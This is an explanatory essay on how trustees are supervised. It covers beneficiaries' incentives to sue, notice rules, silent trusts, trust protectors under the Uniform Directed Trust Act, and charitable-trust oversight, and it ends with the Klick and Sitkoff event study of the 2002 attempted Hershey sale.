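Suppose a trust's beneficiaries have lost $100,000, shared equally, and could recover it all through a lawsuit that costs $30,000. With two beneficiaries, each has lost $50,000, so either could sue alone and end up $20,000 better off. With twenty, each has lost $5,000, and anyone who sued alone would end up $25,000 worse off. As a group, the twenty would still gain $70,000, or $3,500 each if they split the cost. But there is a free-rider problem, because a beneficiary who let the other nineteen pay would gain the full $5,000, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

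In this example, the change comes at four beneficiaries, which a trust could reach in one generation if two children each had two children. Sitkoff wonders whether trusts that last for centuries will eventually need to be governed more like companies, with votes and transferable interests.

Courts can partly ease the problem by ordering the fund to pay the winner's legal costs. One of the twenty beneficiaries would then gain $3,500 by winning. If she lost, she would pay her own $30,000 in costs, plus a $1,500 share of the bank's $30,000 if the court let the bank take its costs from the fund. She would need better than a 90% chance of winning to make the lawsuit worthwhile.

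Ben and Cleo are better placed, though their shares are unequal. At 4% interest, losing $100,000 of capital costs Ben $4,000 a year. Twenty-five years of that lost income is worth about $62,500 today, which leaves about $37,500 of the loss for Cleo. Either could profitably sue alone. If Ben had only five years to live, his share of the loss would be about $18,000, and he would do better to leave the lawsuit to Cleo.

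Sitkoff concludes that lawsuits against trustees are more likely to have merit than lawsuits against company managers. Tritt sees no basis for this, because quarrels over family money are emotional and people read new facts as confirming what they already believe. He adds that a threat to sue has little effect unless beneficiaries sometimes carry it out, and that trustees will find some way to recover the cost. We can use the arithmetic to predict when a beneficiary who cared only about money would sue, but one who resents the bank or Ada may sue on much weaker grounds.

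### Beneficiaries who cannot watch the trustee

If Cleo is four years old, her $37,500 gives her no practical reason to act. A parent might act for her, or a court could appoint a guardian for the lawsuit. Sitkoff calls such arrangements partial solutions at best, partly because court-appointed guardians are often inflexible.

She also cannot count on Ben to object if the bank favors income over growth. He is the adult who sees the accounts, but he gains from that choice. An unborn grandchild is in the same position as Cleo, except that nobody yet knows whether there will be one.

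Some adult beneficiaries are also poor monitors. Many settlors choose a trust because they doubt that their beneficiaries can handle money, yet the traditional rule relies on those beneficiaries to judge how a professional handles it.

Other beneficiaries do not know they have an interest in a trust. In a case reproduced on AnyLaw, a farmer named John Klein died in 1989, leaving property in trust with his son as trustee. Klein's five grandchildren later sued the son, who was their father. The appeal court sent the case back for trial, partly to determine whether the grandchildren had known, or should have known, that they were beneficiaries.

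### What must the trustee tell them?

Under section 813 of the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee must keep the "qualified beneficiaries" reasonably informed about the trust. Roughly, these are the people who can receive money now and those next in line, so Ben and Cleo both count. Within sixty days of accepting the job, the bank must tell them that it is the trustee. It must also tell them that the trust exists, who created it, and that they may ask for a copy of the document. Each year the bank must send Ben a report of the trust's property, income, spending and fees, and Cleo can have one if she asks.

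These rules make the right to sue usable. Some information is valuable only if it comes early enough, and in *Allard v. Pacific National Bank* (1983), a Supreme Court of Washington case, it came too late. J.T. and Georgiana Stone had left property in trust for their two children and then their grandchildren. By 1978 the trusts owned only a quarter of a city block in downtown Seattle, which the Stones had leased out for ninety-nine years at a rent that could never rise. A credit union that had taken over the lease offered $139,900 for the property. The bank, as trustee, asked for at least $200,000, sold the property for exactly that amount, and delivered the deed in August, but didn't tell the children until September.

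The trust document gave the bank full power to sell without the children's consent. The bank argued that it therefore had no duty to tell them beforehand, and the trial judge agreed. He dismissed the case and awarded the bank $51,507.07 in legal fees and costs, payable from the trusts.

The Supreme Court of Washington reversed both rulings. The children could not have vetoed the sale, but they could have made a higher offer. The credit union had a right of first refusal, so it would have had to pay more to keep the property from them. The court held that a trustee must give beneficiaries the material facts before any unusual transaction that significantly affects the trust. It also found that the bank had failed to seek the best price, because it had neither obtained an independent appraisal nor tested the market.

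A rival bid in July would have cost the children far less than a lawsuit that went to the state's highest court. The legislature later wrote similar requirements into the Revised Code of Washington's *Notice and procedure for nonroutine transactions* (2019). Unless there is a compelling reason not to, a trustee must give written notice before a significant nonroutine transaction, and for some of these transactions, including certain sales, must also get an independent appraisal or sell on the open market.

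### Silent trusts

Ada might not want Cleo to know about the money. A settlor who fears that a twenty-year-old will drop out of college after learning about an inheritance can tell the trustee to keep it secret. Lawyers call this a silent trust.

The original Uniform Trust Code let a settlor hide a trust's existence only from beneficiaries under twenty-five. The trustee had to answer older beneficiaries' reasonable requests for information, even if the settlor directed otherwise. These rules were so contentious that the drafters marked them as optional in 2004.

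State rules on informing beneficiaries have grown increasingly varied, according to Morley and Sitkoff's *Making Directed Trusts Work* (2018). Delaware lets a settlor keep beneficiaries uninformed for a period, such as until they reach a certain age. South Dakota lets her restrict or eliminate their right to information. Ohio lets her name a surrogate to receive reports in a beneficiary's place. Morley and Sitkoff add that where a settlor can cancel a trustee's duty to inform, she can also cancel a trust protector's.

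Not telling a beneficiary about the trust greatly weakens deterrence. A $50,000 payment was enough to deter the bank from secretly buying the building when the bank had a 40% chance of having to pay. If Cleo has never heard of the trust and that chance falls to 2%, the payment would have to be $1,000,000, which is the whole fund.

Tritt's point about bias could support withholding some information, since a beneficiary who already distrusts the trustee may find new grounds for suspicion in every report. But a judge can reject a claim based on mistaken suspicion, and a beneficiary who knows nothing will never bring a claim at all.

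A surrogate preserves supervision while giving Ada most of what she wants, provided that the surrogate reads the reports and is independent of the bank. Letting the bank go decades without reporting to anyone is much harder to defend. The bank would still owe legal duties, but nobody else would know if it breached them.

### Should a living settlor be able to sue?

If Ada had set up an irrevocable trust while she was alive, she might have monitored the trustee very well. She would know what she meant by the terms and might understand investments better than Ben does. Langbein argues that most settlors would want the right to sue, so the law should give it to them unless the trust document says otherwise.

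Sitkoff thinks this could reduce agency costs in two ways. Ada could act when Ben was careless or Cleo was too young, and she could enforce her own terms against everyone else. For example, if she could take the bank to court, it would be less likely to accept $80,000 from Ben and Cleo to help break up the fund.

The standard objection comes from company law. Easterbrook and Fischel warned that a manager told to serve two masters "has been freed of both and is answerable to neither." A company director who must please both shareholders and employees can defend almost any decision as good for one or the other. A second possible plaintiff might also make trustees even more cautious, and observers already think they are too cautious.

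How serious this is depends on what Ada could sue about. If she could complain only that the bank had broken the trust's terms or its fiduciary duties, the bank would still have one set of instructions, with one more person able to enforce it. If she could challenge any investment she disliked, the bank would have two masters, since Ada might want bonds when Ben and Cleo would do better with shares. Sitkoff also asks whether Ada's approval of a transaction should prevent the beneficiaries from suing over it later. It should not, at least in an irrevocable trust. Otherwise the bank could escape liability to Ben and Cleo by persuading Ada, who no longer bears the loss, to approve the transaction.

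Taxes also discourage settlors from keeping a right to sue. Under the traditional rule, a settlor can sue only if she is also a beneficiary, and keeping an interest in the trust would probably bring the property back into her taxable estate. Many wealthy people create irrevocable trusts to avoid that result. Sitkoff therefore warns against concluding that settlors do not want the right to sue just because they rarely keep it. He adds that recent tax rulings suggested a settlor could keep a power to replace the trustee without incurring the tax, and that this power might serve much the same purpose as a right to sue.

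The tax argument is weaker for ordinary families. In 2026 the federal estate tax exempts the first $15 million of a person's estate, so it would not apply to Ada's $1 million either way.

Tritt accepts that settlor standing might reduce agency costs but considers it impractical. He worries that a retained right to sue could expose trust property to the settlor's creditors. It would also blur the separation between the settlor and the trust, one of the reasons for using a trust. If the right were automatic, a badly advised settlor might not know to give it up. These objections apply mainly to making standing the default. A well-advised settlor with no creditor or tax concerns could still reasonably choose it.

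He also accuses Sitkoff of inconsistency. Sitkoff wants settlors to be able to sue because beneficiaries may be feckless or incompetent, yet he also wants to make it easier for those beneficiaries to remove trustees and change trusts. The criticism is fair but doesn't defeat Sitkoff's position, because courts can reject foolish removal requests but still need someone to sue before they can act on a breach of trust.

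Tritt's most damaging objection is that the reform would cover few trusts. It could not help with a trust made by will, or with any trust after the settlor's death, unless someone inherited her right to sue. Ada's natural heir is Ben, who might be a party to the bargain she wanted to prevent. The right would be useful after her death only if it went to someone with nothing to gain from breaking the trust.

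The Uniform Trust Code gives a living settlor a smaller power. Under Utah's version, the Utah Code's *Removal of trustee* (2026), a settlor, cotrustee or qualified beneficiary can ask a court to remove the trustee, and the court can also act on its own. But this gives the settlor no right to the annual reports that might help her decide when to ask.

### Removing a trustee

Winning a lawsuit can recover the fund's losses but leave the same bank in charge. Beneficiaries may need the power to remove a bad trustee, and the possibility of removal may also push a mediocre trustee to do better. Some poor service is also too minor to sue over. If the bank takes weeks to return Ben's calls and its investments are merely dull, he may have no claim for damages.

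Courts traditionally removed a trustee only for dishonesty or a serious breach of trust, not for a simple disagreement. They were even more reluctant to remove a trustee whom the settlor had chosen. If the settlor knew about a fault when she appointed the trustee, the beneficiaries could not later use it as grounds for removal unless the trustee was entirely unfit.

Sitkoff thinks these rules suited a time when trustees had narrow powers and settlors usually picked them for personal reasons, but Ada may never have met the person who now runs her account.

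Section 706 of the Uniform Trust Code keeps the traditional grounds for removal and adds no-fault removal. A court can remove a trustee that has done nothing wrong if all the qualified beneficiaries ask, or if circumstances have changed substantially. The court must also find that removal best serves all the beneficiaries and is consistent with the trust's material purposes, and that a suitable replacement is available. McManus (2016), in *'No-fault' removal of trustees under the MUTC*, describes the change in Massachusetts, where courts could previously remove a trustee only for cause, such as incapacity or misconduct. According to the Colorado Bar Association's *Part 7 Office of Trustee*, a settlor can alter the Code's removal rules in the trust document, so Ada could make her bank easier or harder to replace.

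Beneficiaries can use the threat of removal equally well for good and bad purposes. Keeping the job is worth about $47,000 in profit to Ada's bank, so it would make an effort to please Ben and Cleo. If they want prompt answers and lower fees, Ada would probably approve. But if they want the bank to buy the oil shares she prohibited, the same profit gives it a reason to find a loophole in her instructions. Tritt fears that beneficiaries would threaten to remove a trustee unless it handed over the capital.

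The court's approval is only a partial safeguard. A judge should refuse a petition that complains about the ban on oil shares, but Ben and Cleo could complain about slow service instead. They may not need to file anything if the bank gives in first. If the court removes the bank, the Code lets the qualified beneficiaries choose the successor by unanimous agreement, unless the trust document provides another method. Ben and Cleo could then look for a bank that reads instructions loosely.

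Sitkoff favors somewhat easier removal, especially of large institutions. He doubts that one big bank is much better than another at carrying out a settlor's wishes, particularly after a merger or a change of staff. Banks that could lose existing trusts would have to compete to keep them, as well as to win new customers. He cites strong evidence that company shareholders do worse when managers are protected from takeovers, but he sets aside the important possibility that easier removal would deter people from creating trusts. Shareholders mostly want the same thing from a company, and they have no equivalent of Ada, whose instructions may be unpopular because they cost her family money. He also concedes in a footnote that competition for the approval of current beneficiaries could hurt future ones.

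According to Sitkoff, settlors who let the beneficiaries replace a trustee commonly require the new one to be independent too. This seems a sensible compromise when the trustee is a professional. Ben and Cleo could replace a bank that neglected them but could not appoint Ben's best friend. The compromise would be less suitable if Ada had chosen a particular person she trusted to refuse her family's requests.

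### A monitor who outlives the settlor

Ada could also let someone outside the family remove the bank as trustee. In her will, she might name her old friend Grace as trust protector, with power to replace the bank and to approve changes to the trust's terms. Grace would need to remember what Ada wanted and notice if the bank stopped doing it, but she wouldn't need to know anything about investing.

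Protectors first became common in offshore trusts, where wealthy people put property under the control of foreign trustees and wanted someone to oversee them. Sitkoff thinks the idea spread to ordinary trusts because it solves much of the problem with settlor standing. A protector avoids the tax difficulty and can continue to serve after the settlor dies. Unlike Ben and Cleo, Grace would gain nothing from breaking up the fund.

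But Grace loses nothing if the fund shrinks, either. Protectors often serve unpaid, and she might not open the bank's reports for years. She will also die. Ada can let her choose a successor, who can choose another, but Sitkoff admits that the connection to the settlor weakens with each successor. The third protector may know Ada only from the trust document, much as the bank does.

A protector may also misuse power. Grace could demand favors from the bank in return for leaving it in place. Sitkoff thinks the savings will probably outweigh these new agency costs, though he offers no measurements. His view is most plausible when the protector's powers are narrow, because she can then stop the bank from doing harm but can do little harm herself.

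### Who monitors the protector?

State laws differ on whether protectors owe fiduciary duties to the beneficiaries. Delaware presumes that a protector who directs the trustee has these duties, but lets the settlor remove them. In 2017 a Delaware court dismissed a complaint against a protector because the trust document said that the position carried no fiduciary duties. South Dakota imposes no such duties on a "trust protector" unless the trust document does. The ACTEC Foundation's *Directed Trusts Laws and Related Uniformed Acts* raises the question of whom a beneficiary can sue if the protector owes no duty and the trustee is excused for following the protector's orders.

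The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017) is a model statute covering people other than the trustee who have power over a trust, whom it calls trust directors. Sixteen states had enacted it by 2023, according to the Council of the District of Columbia's *B25-0225* (2023). Morley and Sitkoff praise it highly, but Morley was its reporter and Sitkoff chaired the drafting committee.

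The Act imposes fiduciary duties on whoever holds the power. If Ada lets Grace choose the investments, Grace owes Ben and Cleo the same duties of loyalty and prudence as a trustee in her position would, and Ada can reduce those duties only as far as she could reduce a trustee's. A court can remove Grace on the same grounds as it could remove a trustee. Ada can also limit Grace's burden, for example by requiring her to act only when a beneficiary asks.

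The drafters had more trouble deciding what the bank should do if Grace gives it a bad order. Imagine that she tells it to sell Ada's $200,000 building to her husband for $120,000. The main approaches are:

| Law | When must the bank refuse? |
|---|---|
| Original Uniform Trust Code | If the order is manifestly contrary to the trust's terms, or the bank knows it is a serious breach of Grace's duty |
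| Uniform Directed Trust Act | If obeying would be willful misconduct by the bank |
| Alaska, Nevada, New Hampshire and South Dakota, read literally | Grace's breach is never a reason to refuse |

Supporters of the last approach argue that Ada could have made Grace the sole trustee, and only Grace would then have been liable. They conclude that Ben and Cleo are no worse off if the bank carries out Grace's orders without any duty of its own. Morley and Sitkoff reply that Ada did not make that choice, and that trust law has always made a trustee answerable to the beneficiaries in some way. They also doubt that judges would let a bank off completely. The Act's standard gives Ben and Cleo a second defendant in the worst cases, but the Act does not define "willful misconduct". Delaware's definition requires malice, or conduct designed to defraud or to seek an unconscionable advantage, so a bank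 that knew the price was far too low but meant no harm might escape liability there.

Under the Act, the bank and Grace must share information that each reasonably needs for their own work, but neither has to monitor the other or warn the family. This rejects the result of *Rollins v. Branch Banking & Trust*, a 2002 Virginia case in which someone other than the trustee controlled the investments and kept them badly concentrated. The court held the trustee liable for failing to tell the beneficiaries about the risk, though not for the concentration itself.

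The drafters feared that a duty to warn would restore the responsibility the settlor had taken from the trustee. But the bank may be the first to see the danger, and it could write to Ben with little effort. Under the Act, the bank must still send its ordinary reports and answer reasonable questions, so Ben could find out for himself that Grace had put most of the fund into one company. The beneficiaries are therefore left to monitor the protector, even though their weaknesses as monitors were a reason to appoint her.

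The Act has a larger gap for a protector like Grace, whose main job is to decide whether the bank should stay as trustee. It excludes a power to appoint or remove a trustee because its drafters did not want to disturb the many existing trusts that give this power to a relative or friend. Morley and Sitkoff explain that someone with only this power does not have a trust director's duties. Unless the trust document says otherwise, Grace need not give a reason for dismissing the bank.

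This leaves a way around the duties the Act does impose. Grace would be liable if she had power over investments and ordered the bank to sell the building to her husband at a low price. With only the power to dismiss the bank, she could instead hint that it will lose the account unless it sells. The bank would be fully liable if it agreed, since nobody had the authority to direct it, and that should make it hesitate. But the $80,000 gain would go to Grace's household, and Ben and Cleo might never learn why the bank sold. Ada could make this harder by stating in the will that Grace must give the family written reasons for any dismissal and use the power in good faith for their benefit.

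## Who watches a charitable trustee?

Ben and Cleo may be poor monitors, but they know that Ada left them the money, and a court will hear their complaints. Suppose Ada had also left $1,000,000 for a bank to spend on scholarships for nursing students. Thousands of people might one day apply, but none of them could claim any of the money as their own. If the bank invested the money badly, there would be fewer scholarships, but the students who went without would never find out why.

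A private trust normally needs beneficiaries a court can identify, so that somebody has a reason to enforce it. A charitable trust instead needs a charitable purpose, such as relieving poverty or advancing education, and the people it helps usually cannot sue the trustees. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) cites a 2006 decision in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to let a school's alumni association sue the trustees of the charitable trust that funds the school.

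A charitable trust can also last for ever. Ada's family trust will end when Ben dies, and Cleo will then collect what is left and see how much there is. Nobody ever collects the capital of the scholarship fund, so it has no residual claimant and no final accounting. If a charitable trust's purpose becomes impossible, impracticable or illegal, a court can choose a similar one under the doctrine of cy pres. A standard example is a nineteenth-century trust to care for old horses that had pulled fire wagons and streetcars.

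### The attorney general

In the United States, the main person who can sue a charitable trustee is the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. The role comes from England, where the attorney general brought such cases for the Crown. An American attorney general can investigate a charity, seek repayment of misused money and ask a court to replace the trustees.

However, the attorney general has nothing to gain or lose from how well Ada's scholarship fund does. Most attorneys general are elected, and few voters will notice a dull investment policy. Klick and Sitkoff quote the legal scholar Evelyn Brody's report that cynics think "A.G." stands for "aspiring governor". They warn that an attorney general will usually ignore a charity and, when a case does attract attention, may pursue political advantage at the expense of the charity's purpose.

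State charity offices have few staff. Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, surveyed these offices in 2013 and 2014 and counted about 355 lawyers and other staff across 48 states and other jurisdictions. Thirty-one percent of the jurisdictions had less than one full-time post for overseeing charities, and only 19% had ten or more. Among attorney general's offices alone, 39% had less than one full-time post.

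The survey is more than ten years old, but Gano and Emerson (2025), both retired state charity officials, describe much the same situation in *Toward the Ideal of Uniformity, Transparency and Efficiency in State Regulation*. They put the number of American charities at about 1.4 million, which would be nearly 4,000 for each of the 355 staff. Reviewing that many would take one person about eighteen years at a rate of one charity every working day.

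Gano and Emerson say that most state resources go into processing registrations, and that investigations generally start with a complaint, a required notice or a news report. Ada's scholarship fund might never produce any of these. When Lott and colleagues asked 39 offices about their most common areas of enforcement, 62% named fundraising abuses and 36% named the enforcement of trusts. If Ada paid for the fund in full, it would not need to raise money, so the enforcement that offices mentioned most would not reach it.

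Still, states do take some enforcement action. The *Annual Report on State Enforcement and Regulation* (2024) from NASCO, the national association of state charity officials, describes a year of enforcement cases state by state. Some supervision is also cheap. Gano and Emerson describe how New York officials searched charities' federal tax filings for loans to officers and directors, which are illegal in that state. The officials got almost all the charities to comply by sending letters, without going to court.

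Whether more money would help is disputed. Klick and Sitkoff think the problem is structural, because a larger budget would not change what an elected official gains from supervising charities. An Urban Institute brief, however, found a correlation between the staffing of state charity offices and how much enforcement and outreach they did. Staffing may not be the cause, since a state that cares about charities may both hire more staff and bring more cases. But an office with less than one full-time post cannot search thousands of filings, whatever its incentives. More staff would probably catch more illegal loans, but they would do less to stop an attorney general from intervening for political reasons.

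### The Charity Commission for England and Wales

In England and Wales, a specialist regulator, the Charity Commission, does most of this work. It keeps a public register of charities, collects their accounts and can open a formal inquiry. It can also suspend or remove trustees and appoint a manager to run a charity temporarily. The Commission is a government department, but ministers cannot direct how it uses these powers, and its leaders are not elected.

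The Commission has several hundred staff and about 170,000 registered charities. Even with only 300 staff, it would have fewer than 600 charities per staff member, compared with nearly 4,000 in the American calculation. The comparison is rough because the two countries count charities differently and the Commission has other duties.

An appointed regulator has less reason than an aspiring governor to please local voters, but no greater stake in Ada's scholarship fund. It may also grow too close to the charities it regulates. Klick and Sitkoff mention this risk in discussing proposals for an American agency, and describe the English experience as "not … entirely happy". In 2013 the United Kingdom's National Audit Office concluded that the Commission was not regulating charities effectively and used its powers too little. A commission seems likely to reduce the political danger more than the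 danger of neglect.

### Letting donors sue

Donors often care about a charity's purpose more than any official does. At common law, though, donors cannot enforce a charitable gift unless they reserved that right when they made it.

*Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997) shows how strict this rule can be. The foundation had given the university money for scholarships in medical fields. It later learned that the university had closed its nursing school, and alleged that the money had gone into general funds. The foundation still existed, knew what it had intended and was willing to pay to sue, but the Connecticut Supreme Court held that it could not. The foundation had not reserved the right to sue, and a state statute on charitable funds did not give it one. Although the gift was to a university rather than a trust, the law on supervising charitable corporations comes from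 the law of charitable trusts.

A New York appeal court took the opposite view in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001). R. Brinkley Smithers had promised the hospital $10 million for the treatment of alcoholism. After he died, his widow objected to the hospital's plan to sell the program's building, and it emerged that the hospital had moved some of the gift into its general funds. The attorney general reached a settlement with the hospital, but Smithers's widow thought it inadequate. The court let her sue on behalf of her husband's estate, reasoning that a donor is better placed than the attorney general to watch over a gift.

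Section 405(c) of the Uniform Trust Code lets the settlor of a charitable trust, among others, sue to enforce it. Klick and Sitkoff counted eighteen states and the District of Columbia that had adopted this provision or a variant by 2006. Courts in California and New York had also allowed such suits, so almost half the states gave donors standing. A few other states let private individuals sue if the attorney general chooses not to.

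A donor who spends $30,000 on a lawsuit gets none of it back, since any recovery goes to the charity. She may still sue if a university has spent her scholarship money on something else, but she is less likely to sue if the fund earned 4% when it could have earned 5%. Donor standing therefore seems better suited to protecting the purpose of a gift than to improving the investments.

The donor's right to enforce the trust also becomes less useful after the donor's death, as it does in a family trust. The Code gives the right to the settlor and does not mention heirs. If Ben inherited it, he would gain nothing from a well-run scholarship fund. If Ada's will returned the money to her family when the scholarships became impossible, he would benefit from proving that they were impossible. The Smithers case was different because the estate's representative wanted the hospital to keep treating alcoholics.

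### Hired monitors and named enforcers

Manne (1999), in *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations*, proposed that a charity or its founder contract with a paid, independent firm to check both the charity's finances and its charitable work. The firm could sue trustees who broke the charity's rules or their fiduciary duties.

Manne preferred monitoring firms to giving many more people standing because he feared frivolous lawsuits. He also thought attorneys general chose cases for political reasons. A monitoring firm would have a reputation to protect and would lose business if it did poor work.

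That last step depends on who the customer is. If the trustees choose the monitor and decide whether to renew its contract, a firm that never complains may get the most business. Ada could prevent this by naming the firm in her will and letting only a court replace it, but the firm could then neglect the job without much fear of losing it. A workable version might have a judge review the contract every few years, with evidence from people who have no stake in keeping the firm.

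Cost also limits the idea. If monitoring cost $5,000 a year, it would take about one-eighth of the $40,000 or so that Ada's scholarship fund earns for students. A charity worth $5 billion could spend $5 million a year on monitoring, only 0.1% of its assets. Hired monitors therefore make the most sense for large charities or for groups of small ones that share a firm. In 2008, nine years after Manne proposed the idea, Klick and Sitkoff called it perhaps the most intriguing of the alternatives but still theoretical.

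Trusts that are neither charitable nor for the benefit of particular people already have something similar. Ada might want to leave money to look after her horse or maintain a private monument. Courts traditionally would not enforce such a trust, because it had no beneficiary who could sue. The Uniform Trust Code now allows these trusts within limits and lets the settlor name someone to enforce them. If she names nobody, a court can appoint someone. One kind of Cayman Islands trust goes further by letting only named enforcers enforce it, even if it also has human beneficiaries.

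These laws suggest that a trust can work without an identifiable beneficiary if it has an identifiable enforcer. Ada could give Grace a similar role over the scholarships. But the trust for the horse will end when the horse dies, and the Code limits most other trusts of this kind to twenty-one years. A scholarship fund with no end date would need a long line of successors to Grace, each knowing less about Ada and having no money at stake. A firm might last longer than a friend, but it would be more expensive and would never have met Ada either.

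### The attempted sale of Hershey

Scholars have long assumed that weak supervision lets charitable trustees waste money, but their evidence was mostly anecdotal. Klick and Sitkoff found an event that let them estimate the cost.

In 1909 the chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine created a trust to pay for a boarding school for orphans. By 2002 the trust owned a little under a third of the Hershey Company's shares, but special voting rights gave it more than three-quarters of the votes, so the trustees could decide who ran the company. They also had over half of the school's money in that one business, so a decade of poor chocolate sales could have left the school with much less to spend on the children.

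On July 25, 2002, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the trustees planned to sell their controlling interest. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop them, arguing that a buyer might close factories and lay off local workers. A judge temporarily blocked the sale on September 4. On September 17, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject all the bids.

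Klick and Sitkoff wanted to know whether the trustees had been using their votes well. If the trustees had already made the managers run the company as profitably as possible, news that the trustees were leaving would have given other investors no reason to pay more for its shares. A large rise in the share price would suggest that the company was worth more without them. The same prices could also show what the attorney general's intervention cost.

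They used an event study, a standard method in finance for separating the effect of a piece of news from ordinary market movements. The method assumes that share prices quickly reflect public information and that a company's shares usually move with the market in a fairly stable way. The expected return on Hershey shares for day *t* was:

expected return = λ + φ × market return

Klick and Sitkoff estimated the constants λ and φ from the 100 trading days before the news, using the S&P 500 index as the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. On July 25, for example, the shares rose 25.3%, from $62.50 to $78.30. The expected return, given the market's movement that day, was −0.2%, so the abnormal return was 25.5%.

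| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | The trustees plan to sell | 25.3% | −0.2% | 25.5% |
| September 4 | A judge blocks the sale for now | −4.1% | 0.6% | −4.7% |
| September 18 | The trustees have given up | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

(The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding.) All three movements were in the direction Klick and Sitkoff had predicted. The fall on September 18 was smaller than the rise in July, which makes sense because the lawsuit had already made investors doubt the sale would happen. The evidence about the injunction is less clear. The shares had an abnormal gain of 3% the next day, perhaps because newspapers reported that legal experts expected the trustees to win on appeal.

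### Could something else have moved the price?

Hershey's workers had been on strike for part of the 100 days used to estimate the normal relationship between the company's stock returns and the market's. The results hardly changed when Klick and Sitkoff left out the strike period, used periods after the attempted sale, or used other market indexes.

Klick and Sitkoff also looked at six competitors. None had an unusual return on September 18, but Cadbury Schweppes, Tootsie Roll and ConAgra all had unusually large gains on July 25, so other news may have helped food companies that day. When they adjusted for those three companies' returns, Hershey's abnormal return was still 22.6%, down from 25.5%.

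The news may also have leaked. Hershey shares had abnormal gains of about 5% and 3% on the two days before the announcement, so the main estimate may be too low. But the company had reported good earnings on the first of those days, and the shares had been falling sharply before that, so it was reasonable for Klick and Sitkoff to leave those gains out.

A bigger concern is that the study covers only one company. In a study of 100 mergers, an odd day at one company hardly affects the average, but here it could account for the whole result. The usual tests also assume that abnormal returns follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a single company's returns may not.

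One answer uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known average and standard deviation (a measure of how widely values typically spread). At most 1/*k*² of outcomes can lie *k* or more standard deviations from the average. The July return was 21.25 standard deviations away and the September 18 return was 9.83, so whatever the distribution, returns that extreme would occur on at most about 0.2% and 1% of days, respectively.

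This works only if the estimated standard deviation is right, and it might be too low if Hershey shares had been unusually calm beforehand. Klick and Sitkoff therefore picked 600 other days at random from the three years on either side and calculated how unusual Hershey's returns were on those days. Compared with those days, a movement as large as the one on July 25 would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time, and a fall as large as the one on September 18 about 0.2% of the time. The figure for the injunction was 9%, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In a sample of 556 daily returns from the competitors, none was more than 8.9 standard deviations from normal.

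These checks make it very hard to believe that the shares jumped by coincidence. They cannot show why investors thought the company would be worth more after a sale, or whether other charities have similar problems.

### How much money was at stake?

Klick and Sitkoff estimate that the company was worth $2.7 billion more to all shareholders on the open market than under the trust's control (range $2.4 billion to $3 billion). The trust's share of that was about $850 million (range $760 million to $940 million), or 15% of its value in 2002.

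These figures appear to be too high because the calculation applies the 25.5% abnormal return to $10.7 billion, the company's value at the end of July 25. An abnormal return is a percentage of the company's value the day before, which was about $8.5 billion. The gain was therefore closer to $2.2 billion, and the trust's share a little under $700 million. With the 22.6% return that allows for the competitors, the figures are about $1.9 billion and $600 million.

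Other evidence suggests a larger loss. Investors on July 25 could not be sure that a sale would happen, so the share price probably did not reflect the full value of a sale. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, eventually offered about $89 a share in cash and stock, $26.50 more than the price before the news. Klick and Sitkoff do not rely on this bid, because Wrigley's managers might have bid too much in order to build a bigger company. The next-best bid, from Nestlé and Cadbury, was worth about $75 a share, less than the market price on July 25.

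Giving up the sale appears to have cost the trust several hundred million dollars, but calling all of that loss an agency cost requires further argument.

Suppose Hershey had been perfectly run and its shares were worth $60, but a rival would pay $75 because it could save money by combining factories. News of a sale would raise the price by 25% even though the trustees had done nothing wrong as supervisors. Klick and Sitkoff recognize this possibility but reply that the trustees controlled the company and should have taken the higher price for the school's sake, so the trust lost money either way.

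They give a similar answer to the suggestion that the trustees had made the company too cautious to protect the dividends that paid for the school. If the trustees wanted less risk, they could have sold the shares at a higher price and bought a wider range of investments. This is convincing about the loss to the fund, but it means that the figure measures the cost of keeping Hershey for whatever reason and does not show how much of that cost came from careless supervision.

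### Does one chocolate company tell us about other charities?

Klick and Sitkoff suggest that the problem at charitable trusts may be worse than people thought, because Hershey's trust was famous in Pennsylvania and its trustees should have expected scrutiny. They do not claim that other charitable trusts lose 15% of their value.

That argument is plausible for ordinary neglect, but the loss at Hershey came from keeping buyers away from a large public company that the charity controlled, and most charities control no such company. Ada's scholarship fund might suffer from high fees or poor records, and the Hershey study does not measure those losses. The study also examines only one intervention by one attorney general, so it shows that political supervision can be expensive, but we would need many more cases to know how often it is.

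Yoshimori (2022), in *Looking a Gift Horse in the Mouth*, concluded instead that the trust had not greatly affected the company between September 2016 and October 2021. He examined share prices over this period and linked the most unusual movements to the company's revenue, an analyst's recommendation and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

This is weak evidence against the earlier study. The data begin after Hershey's board rejected a $23 billion offer that the food company Mondelez made in 2016. The trustees had no plan to sell during the period studied, so the data could not show how investors would react to one. The results also appear to be based on the levels of Hershey's share price and the S&P 500 instead of their daily returns. Two prices that both rise over five years can seem closely related for that reason alone. Yoshimori still says that the trust destroys value and has too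 much of its money in one company.

His figures for the school's endowment are more awkward for the trustees' critics. The endowment grew from $5.4 billion in 2002 to more than $17 billion in 2020, even after paying for the school. As with Tritt's trustee who bought gold and forgot about it, a good result does not prove the risk was sensible. We would also need to know what a more diversified portfolio would have earned. But anyone who predicted in 2002 that keeping Hershey would ruin the school was wrong.

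### Did Milton Hershey want the highest price?

Ada's family lost $10,000 a year because the bank followed her instruction to avoid oil companies, so the loss was not a failure by the bank. If Milton Hershey wanted his trustees to keep the company, some or all of the money they gave up in 2002 was also the cost of following an instruction. We can't tell from share prices whether the loss came from his instruction or from the trustees' failure, so we have to look at what he wrote.

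The trust document supports the case of the trustees who wanted to sell. It gave them full power to invest and required the income to be "exclusively devoted" to the school. The trustees pointed out that nothing in it required them to keep the company or support the local economy. Opponents of the sale argued that the school's obligation to give preference to local orphans showed a wish to benefit the community. Klick and Sitkoff answer that Hershey may have wanted only to help orphans, starting with those nearby.

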